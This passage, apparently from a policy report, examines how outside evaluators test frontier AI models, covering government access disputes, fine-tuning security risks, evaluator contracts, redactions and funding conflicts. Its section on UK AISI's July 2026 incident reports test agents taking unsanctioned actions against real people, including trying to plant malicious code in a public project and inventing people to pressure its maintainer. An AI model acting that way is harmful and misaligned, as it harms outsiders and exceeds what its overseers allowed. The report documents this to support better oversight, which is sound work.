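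There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but if officials can stop the centre from publishing, they could keep a finding from the public without altering it. For example, CAISI could fine-tune a model, discover that its developer had badly underestimated its dangerous capabilities, and tell only the developer and other agencies. The public would then have only the developer's account. Security is a good reason to keep the training data and the successful method secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold a one-line statement that the developer's score was too low.

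Private reports can still be useful if someone acts on them, but Transformer points out that neither federal officials nor AI companies have to follow CAISI's advice. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government imposed export controls on it in June, but the test results seem to have had little influence on that decision.

### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI publishes more, though selectively. Raconteur counted two detailed published evaluations when the institute had tested 22 models, whose names it withheld. Withholding the names lets the institute describe general trends without embarrassing a developer, but it also prevents readers from comparing a result with the developer's claims about the same model.

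The institute has since published reports on the hacking skill of named models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Developers have also credited it in their system cards with finding vulnerabilities in their models. These examples show that it can report unwelcome results about a named company. They are weaker evidence that it could criticise a developer's fine-tuning, because that would require the developer's records as well as its model.

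The institute's role is also narrow. Under its founding paper, it is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release them. Because it relies on developers' goodwill, it has some incentive to be tactful about their mistakes, although there is no public sign that it has softened a report for this reason.

### The dispute over British access

UK AISI cannot legally require a company to hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The European Commission can legally demand access, as a later section explains. In autumn 2026 it became clear how much UK AISI's position depended on US decisions.

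On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. It had not given the model to UK AISI for testing, the first time it had left the institute out before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that only some US organisations could use the model. UK AISI still had some access to other companies' models, having tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

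Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico's unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report.

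A senior US official, also unnamed, told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The report of the request is therefore well supported by anonymous officials from both governments, but no one described the request on the record.

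It is less certain that this request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* gives the request as the reason, but Anthropic said only that the model was for US organisations. The official's description of the policy is also hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra in late August, unless US agencies had already reviewed that model.

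On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times ran a Reuters story about the report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

The following day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on the record that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. But Google was not one of the companies named in the reported request, so his statement doesn't establish that access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models had resumed. He said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but that a country reliant on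 someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned, the time between the two newspaper reports. That is about 12 working days, roughly the most common testing period in the earlier table. A delay this long could therefore use up an evaluator's whole testing period before release, including any time set aside for fine-tuning. Private evaluators in the US did not face this delay, as Anthropic reportedly gave Mythos 5.1 to American testing organisations. Access in this case depended more on an evaluator's nationality than on whether it was a government body.

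### The security objection

Even a developer that trusts an institute may not want it to fine-tune a model for dangerous capabilities, because the fine-tuned copy could leak or be misused. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines this risk for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of AI companies.

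They rated how much each kind of access would help cause different security failures. A "high" rating means the failure would be much harder to cause without that access. The table shows three of these kinds of access.

| Risk | Prompting the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals, including by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
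| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Getting past its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use for real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after the test | Medium | Not applicable | High |

Hurel and colleagues concluded that the ability to change a model is the riskiest kind of access. Some of their high risk ratings are less worrying for a dangerous-capability test. Tampering is dangerous mainly because a hidden change could affect everyone who later uses the model. An evaluator would train a separate copy, removing its safeguards as part of the test, and the developer would never release that copy and could delete it afterwards.

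The last column also groups fine-tuning with full ability to edit the weights. An evaluator who uploads examples to a developer's training service has much less control than one who can alter any weight directly, and probably poses less risk than the ratings suggest. The remaining danger is that someone obtains the trained copy or keeps using it after the test.

Both the leak and the misuse have precedents. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. WormGPT, a tool for criminals launched the same year, was based on an open model that its creator claimed to have fine-tuned on material about malware. Neither case involved a closed model that an evaluator had trained for a safety test. Meta had distributed LLaMA's weights, whereas a developer can let evaluators fine-tune a model without giving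 them the weights.

Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give, supported the project. The study nevertheless opposes blanket restrictions and recommends ways to make deeper access safe. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers but excludes government regulators, so its ratings apply to bodies like UK AISI only by analogy.

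### UK AISI's July 2026 incident

A recent incident shows that government testers can also lose control of a model. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been comparing two simulated networks, running seven models on them a total of 122 times. It had deliberately given the AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

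In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

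This differs from the leak developers fear. No agent broke out of its isolated environment into the institute's other systems, and AISI does not mention stolen weights or fine-tuning in its account. But it admits that several attempts nearly succeeded and were stopped by vigilant people. A model with extra training in hacking might have succeeded.

The causes seem fixable. The institute had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved, nobody was monitoring the runs live, and a faulty prompt made some tasks look impossible. The institute is now adding tighter network controls and real-time monitoring. Most fine-tuning tests in biology could avoid the biggest of these risks, because a model can answer virology questions without an internet connection.

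Isolation can fail in less dramatic ways. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated environments had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite precautions. There is no reason to think private firms are safer. ITPro has linked incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by the testing firm Irregular.

### Secure ways to fine-tune

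The developer can answer the security objection most simply by hosting the training, so that the original weights and the trained copy both stay on its servers. Hurel and colleagues recommend protections that include isolated fine-tuning, systems that block exports, login details that expire automatically, and session logs. These address two of the main worries, theft of the trained copy and access that continues after the test.

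A drawback of hosted training, particularly for governments, is that the developer could see the data. A nonprofit may accept this for examples it wrote for the test, but a government could hardly upload classified research on pathogens to a company's servers. Yet such data is a government's main advantage over a private evaluator.

The training could instead take place on secure premises. Evaluators could work at the developer's offices, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face break-in. But they would depend on the company for time and staff, and its offices may not be cleared for classified material. The developer could also bring the model to a government facility. CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing, but NIST doesn't say whether developers hand over the weights or whether CAISI can train a model there. If the developer moves the weights, it has to trust another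 organisation's security, which is harder after the July incident.

Privacy-preserving tools are meant to let each side use the other's secrets without seeing them. One is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that hides data even from the computer's owner. In principle, a developer could load its weights into one, a government could load its training data, and only the test scores would come out. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 to develop evaluation methods that keep data confidential. Edwards reports no results and no plans for fine-tuning.

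Even in a secure environment, evaluators would have to decide what to do with the trained copy, because a model can memorise its training data. Hurel and colleagues cite research that partly reconstructed the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A model trained on classified material would therefore need the same protection as the material itself, and it would be safest to delete it once the evaluators had their scores.

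Most useful fine-tuning tests don't need classified data, so a private evaluator could run them through a hosted service just as well as a government could. A government institute is better placed to test what a hostile state could do with secret data, but the tools for running that test on a closed model are the least developed.

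## Contracts and the right to publish

Before a private evaluator gets an unreleased model, it usually signs a contract that limits what it may say afterwards. In November 2025, OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The excerpts use both "Supplier" and "Receiving Party" for the evaluator, so they probably come from more than one contract, and a given evaluator may have agreed to only some of the clauses.

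### OpenAI's published clauses

The definition of confidential information covers anything about OpenAI's business, technology or research that the evaluator learns while doing the work. It also covers the terms of the contract and the "Supplier Work Product", which presumably means the evaluator's test results and reports. The evaluator promises to keep all of this "in strict confidence". The evaluator's findings therefore start out as OpenAI's confidential information. Because the contract's terms are confidential too, the evaluator can't freely tell readers what it forbids.

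A clause on publication lets the evaluator use its work for research, education and academic publication if the use isn't commercial, reveals no confidential information without advance permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. The same clause treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with anything the evaluator created or discovered by using those models. A model, including an individual version or snapshot, counts as unreleased if it isn't available to the general public on the date the evaluator proposes to publish.

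This definition matters for fine-tuning. If an evaluator tests the final version of a model in June and OpenAI launches it in August, the results count as coming from a public model from August onwards. But developers of closed models don't normally release early checkpoints or helpful-only versions, and nobody would release a copy that an evaluator had fine-tuned on virology. Under this clause, the results of dangerous-capability fine-tuning on a closed model therefore stay confidential, no matter how long the original has been on sale.

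Exceptions cover information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it received from someone entitled to share it. One excerpt also exempts work that the evaluator's staff did independently, if they never had access to OpenAI's proprietary information. It also exempts noncommercial research on the public version of a model, even without OpenAI's approval.

Under that excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after the disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. OpenAI might class the details of its training methods as trade secrets. UK AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra about a year after GPT-5 came out, so a finding held back for two years would describe a model at least a generation old.

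The evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires, but it must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. The excerpts contain no exception for an evaluator that warns a government or the public on its own initiative. Other parts of the contracts may include one.

### Which findings could appear without consent

The invented virology model shows how these clauses would work. Its developer published a score of 52%. An evaluator who could only prompt the model reached 55%, and one who could train it reached 74%.

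| What the evaluator wants to report | Before release | After release | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reached 55% by prompting and was not allowed to fine-tune | Needs consent | Can publish the score; needs consent to describe the terms of access | Free |
| The developer stopped its own training run too early | Needs consent | Needs consent, unless the developer has published the details | Free, except for trade secrets |
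| It trained the model to 74% | Needs consent | Needs consent | Free, except for trade secrets |

The table is based on a generous reading of the excerpts, in which the evaluator's contract contains every exception. An evaluator whose contract has only the publication clause would need written approval for all of these reports at any time.

The evaluator that could only prompt the model has the easiest task, because it can publish its 55% result once the same version is on sale. But it may not be free to add that the developer refused its request to fine-tune the model. Without that information, readers could mistake the 55%, which is a minimum, for the model's limit. In practice, OpenAI has let evaluators describe their access. For example, METR's review of the gpt-oss tests, which OpenAI approved, lists the documents and transcripts that the reviewers received.

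An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6. An entry like this stops readers from assuming that the evaluator cleared the model, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator declined.

An evaluator that thinks the developer trained the model badly can freely criticise the method if it appears in a public document such as a system card. If the evaluator learned about the method from private records, it needs permission to publish the criticism. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive to publish little about their elicitation, because doing so makes them harder to criticise.

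The 74% result would be the strongest evidence against the developer's claim, but the evaluator has little right to publish it. If the model is open-weight, this problem ends when the weights are released, as the outside work on Evo 2 shows. With a closed model, the evaluator might be able to repeat the result through a public fine-tuning service, if the developer offers one and its filters accept the data. To be sure that the exception for independent work applied, the evaluator would need to use staff who had never seen the original tests.

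### What publication review has changed

OpenAI says it reviews outside reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. An accuracy check can help evaluators, because the developer may notice that they misunderstood a setting or used a faulty version of a test. It is harder to tell what else changes during the review, and most of the public evidence comes from METR.

In an online comment, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted from its GPT-5 report: details of an "assurance checklist" (background facts that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm), some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and considered the review reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

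The one material edit to METR's post on gpt-oss removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, which METR had included when criticising OpenAI's lack of clear criteria for High. OpenAI asked for the removal because it treats unpublished drafts as confidential. METR kept its criticism, but readers can't tell whether the draft was clearer about the criteria than the final paper.

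Reviewers have also published criticism of a developer's evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued in the report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". This criticism is close to a finding that a developer tested too weakly, although it concerns a survey rather than a training run.

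A company with formal power over an external review doesn't always use it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research accepted tighter limits. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

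The table lists the cases in which the evaluators described the review. It also includes METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and METR's November assessment of Anthropic, both discussed below.

| Evaluators' report | Company's rights | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 (2025) | Review and approval (OpenAI) | Some details and extracts removed |
| METR on the gpt-oss tests (2025) | Review and approval (OpenAI) | Reference to an earlier draft removed |
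| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face break-in (2026) | Redaction (OpenAI) | Non-public information removed; structure, emphasis, clarity and tone edited |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring (2026) | Redaction, which the evaluators could not disclose (OpenAI) | Unknown |
| METR on misalignment risk (October 2026) | Veto and redaction (Anthropic) | Minor changes to wording and method |
| METR on the speed of AI research (November 2026) | Redaction, which METR could disclose (Anthropic) | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

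These cases are probably not typical. METR is unusually open about edits, and a commercial firm may have more to lose by describing them. The table also can't include reports that a developer blocked entirely. Few people might know of such a report, because METR shares information about unreleased models, including the developer's identity, only with the researchers directly involved, who use codenames (METR, 2026).

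### METR's findings on Anthropic

The published case that comes closest to an evaluator catching a developer's underestimate concerns the speed of AI research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where it interviewed staff and studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

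METR compared what it had seen with the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

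Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which begins with a notice that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

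Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show competitors how to go faster too, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

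That is a serious argument, and Anthropic did let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion. But the public has to rely on METR's judgement. This matters more than usual because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so other experts might have read it differently.

With the same rights, an evaluator who had trained the virology model to 74% could report that the developer's 52% was too low and that the company had withheld the details. This would be enough to warn a regulator or a customer, but other scientists could not tell whether the evaluator had made a mistake, such as training the model on the test questions.

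### The autumn 2026 dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Late that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation among its safety measures. The accord did not specify how evaluations should work, so the companies and evaluators had to negotiate the terms.

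Reuters reported in October that the companies had been asking for far more control in private. In the story, carried by The Indian Express, two unnamed people said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person familiar with Anthropic's talks with some evaluators said they appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the visiting teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. These terms match the clauses that OpenAI had published the year before.

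Anthropic replied that Reuters had not accurately described all of its discussions. It said that in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, the evaluators controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

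The unnamed people's claims could still be true despite these replies. Anthropic was describing its current talks, and Reuters had reported that the company's position had changed. OpenAI's reply describes better terms than its 2025 excerpts, which require written approval before any publication. Most likely, both companies started from something like their usual contracts and made concessions in October, after making public promises they could not keep under those contracts.

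The evaluators had also been pressing for better terms. In a public letter in September, they set out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

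Anthropic announced its own system the next day, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The system has three tiers. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights, plus access close to an employee's. METR is in this tier, and Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices.

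SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. It therefore needs Anthropic's permission to publish, even though it is the evaluator best placed to judge whether Anthropic has under-tested its models in biology. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. Biological details may warrant extra care, but Anthropic could provide it through the narrow redactions it already uses for METR.

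METR's November findings do not show how well these new terms work. McCandlish said that project was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them.

### Disclosure terms in OpenAI's November agreements

Apollo Research has published fairly detailed terms for its embedded assessment at OpenAI. It will write two reports, each covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, according to the terms thezvi quotes.

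Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells the assessors that a biology training run ended early because of a deadline, while the model's score was still rising. If the training records show the same thing, Apollo can report it, subject to redaction. If the only evidence is the conversation, OpenAI has to confirm the claim before Apollo can report it. This rule is reasonable because an employee can be mistaken or know only part of the story. But a company has little incentive to confirm an embarrassing remark, so the right to report that OpenAI declined is valuable, provided that Apollo can describe the subject clearly enough for readers to understand what is missing.

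OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to. If other employees approach the assessors, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio. This makes it very hard for an engineer to report a weak test in confidence. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and that in many cases it approves each member of the assessors' teams.

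The terms differ between the four organisations. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce trained a copy of a model to look for hidden capabilities, that copy would presumably count as an internal model, so the findings might never be published. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns, though Zvi Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. Still, Apollo's terms clearly improve on the 2025 excerpts, which mention no right to disclose redactions and allow OpenAI to refuse approval for any reason.

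### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, a month before it announced these agreements. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

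The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in.

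The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not shown outsiders exactly what the researchers shared, and the researchers may have broken a legitimate rule while trying to help an evaluator. Either way, employees now know that colleagues who worked with METR lost their jobs in a dispute over information. Staff who are unsure what is allowed will probably say less to outsiders. OpenAI could reduce this effect by giving its staff and the assessors the same written list of what employees may share.

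The three researchers later described the November agreements as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access the week of the dismissal. The researchers have a personal quarrel with OpenAI, but the published terms support their claim about access.

### Trade secrets, hazardous detail and softened reports

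Developers can reasonably want some control over publication to protect trade secrets and to keep hazardous training data and methods from spreading. As with CAISI's findings, neither reason justifies withholding the bare statement that a developer's score was too low. It is harder to decide whether to publish the evidence behind that statement. A chart showing that the developer stopped training while the score was still rising would be good evidence of under-elicitation, but it might also reveal something about the developer's methods. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk can lead to arguments and redactions.

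*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers have a narrow right to redact sensitive information while the evaluator keeps editorial control. The evaluator would also state whether any redactions were material to its conclusions. To protect trade secrets, the paper suggests controls on what evaluators can take off the premises and a cooling-off period before evaluators work for a competitor. These measures address leaks directly, so the company has less reason to control the text.

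The same paper recommends that serious unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, and in some cases to a government. This would help when the evidence is too sensitive to publish, because someone other than the evaluator could read the unredacted version. Otherwise, nobody outside the two organisations can judge whether a redaction protected a secret or hid an embarrassing fact.

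*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader case against withholding evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. She considers talk of auditing premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI. Fine-tuning tests have a similar problem, since there is no agreed rule for how long to train a model before concluding that it lacks a capability. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because other accountants know which checks the work involved, but evaluators do not yet have that kind of shared standard.

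Readers can learn of a redaction if the evaluator is allowed to disclose it. But evaluators can also soften a report before the developer sees it, by choosing a milder word or leaving out a criticism they expect to cause trouble. Comparing the submitted draft with the published text would not reveal this. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say the problem arises because evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

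There is direct evidence that this pressure affects what evaluators write. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their Hugging Face report. They also said they had edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redacted non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed.

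The evaluators were honest to admit this, and their reasoning is understandable. If they had written a blunter report, they might not have been invited back, and the public would then have learned nothing. METR does publish unwelcome findings, as it did when it criticized Anthropic in May and November. But it is unclear whether those findings would have been harsher if METR had not needed Anthropic's cooperation again, and evaluators with less public support may be more cautious.

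METR's handling of its May review suggests a partial remedy. It published both the original and the updated version, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that readers use the original. An evaluator could go further by publishing, before it starts, what it will report for each possible result. For the virology model, it could commit to stating whether its best score passed 70%, whether it was allowed to fine-tune the model, and how long it had. If the developer agreed to those statements in advance, neither side could easily weaken them after seeing the results.

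## Funding ties, and what studies of other auditors show

An evaluator with the right to publish a harsh report may still hesitate to write one because it wants another contract from the developer, free use of the developer's models or an invitation to test the next one. There is little direct evidence of how much this matters in AI testing, but researchers have measured the effect in other fields where companies pay for checks on their own products.

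### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models. Some decline on principle. The company says that payment never depends on the results. That policy rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but assessors may still hope to get more work. OpenAI doesn't name the assessors that accept, so it's unclear whether Apollo Research or SecureBio is among them. Both have had grants from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

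METR has the clearest funding policy. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funding comes mainly from other donations, with some money from UK AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. Its supporters also include The Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, so an evaluator can get substantial funding without AI companies, though lesser-known evaluators might find it harder.

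Philanthropic funding can also tie an evaluator to AI companies. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and METR has received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic named both men as investors when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. This tie is much weaker than a fee that a company can stop paying, because the donors don't decide who gets to test Anthropic's models. Donors who give because they fear AI could also have the opposite influence, by welcoming alarming findings more than reassuring ones.

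Commercial evaluators such as Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) need customers. Irregular announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. The money makes it less dependent on any one customer's fees, but its investors expect it to grow, and its customers include frontier developers. Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, which avoids the commercial tie but leaves them exposed to political pressure.

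### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

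Accenture also helps to sell Anthropic's products. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025, and that Accenture agreed to train 30,000 consultants to spread the use of Claude among businesses. Anthropic describes a joint product meant to help companies put Claude Code, its programming tool, at the centre of their software development. If Faculty found that Anthropic had badly underestimated Claude's hacking skill, Accenture would have to explain this to clients it had advised to adopt Claude.

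The companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address this potential conflict, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

A month later, Anthropic published its criteria for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They include holding no equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially. Accenture can probably meet the second criterion. It reported revenue of $69.7 billion for its 2025 financial year, so even a large contract with Anthropic would be a small part of its business. But a firm that doesn't need a client to survive can still lose a lot by giving it a bad report. There is no public evidence that Accenture has softened a finding, and its evaluation work has only just begun.

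### How a tie could soften a report

The simplest pressure is the wish for repeat business. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Strict agencies risked losing customers, and investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages.

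The developer's choice of evaluator can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators, who differ in skill and training data, would get the invented virology model to score 55%, 58%, 63%, 66% and 74%. Only the last would show that the model passes the 70% danger line. A developer that knows from earlier tests which evaluators tend to get low scores can hire the first, and the public will read an honest report of 55%. Choosing at random would give a one-in-five chance of finding the problem. CNA reports that experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which both pick their own reviewers.

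Free model access ties evaluators to developers even if they refuse payment. METR uses a significant amount of it for evaluations, research and engineering. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has written that several developers provide this access even when METR isn't evaluating their models. A developer that took offence and withdrew access could therefore disrupt much more than one test. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free access gives it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship" with the companies. Fine-tuning could strengthen this tie, because training a large model takes computing power that a nonprofit would otherwise have to buy.

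People also move between developers and evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes risks that include evaluators still owning shares in a former employer, often because they can't sell them yet, and evaluators later taking jobs at companies they have tested. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, sold all their stock in the company to avoid a real or perceived conflict of interest. Barnes had also signed a leaving agreement that banned disparaging the company, though later legal advice suggested the ban was probably unenforceable.

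Personal ties are harder to remove than financial ones. METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. This is especially true of fine-tuning, since few people outside the developers have trained a frontier model. Excluding everyone who has worked at a developer would rule out many of the people best able to find a hidden capability.

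Evaluators depend on companies for access even when no money or credits change hands. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI withdraw without public notice. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships influenced this offer and made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but small decisions like these can make a report milder without introducing false statements.

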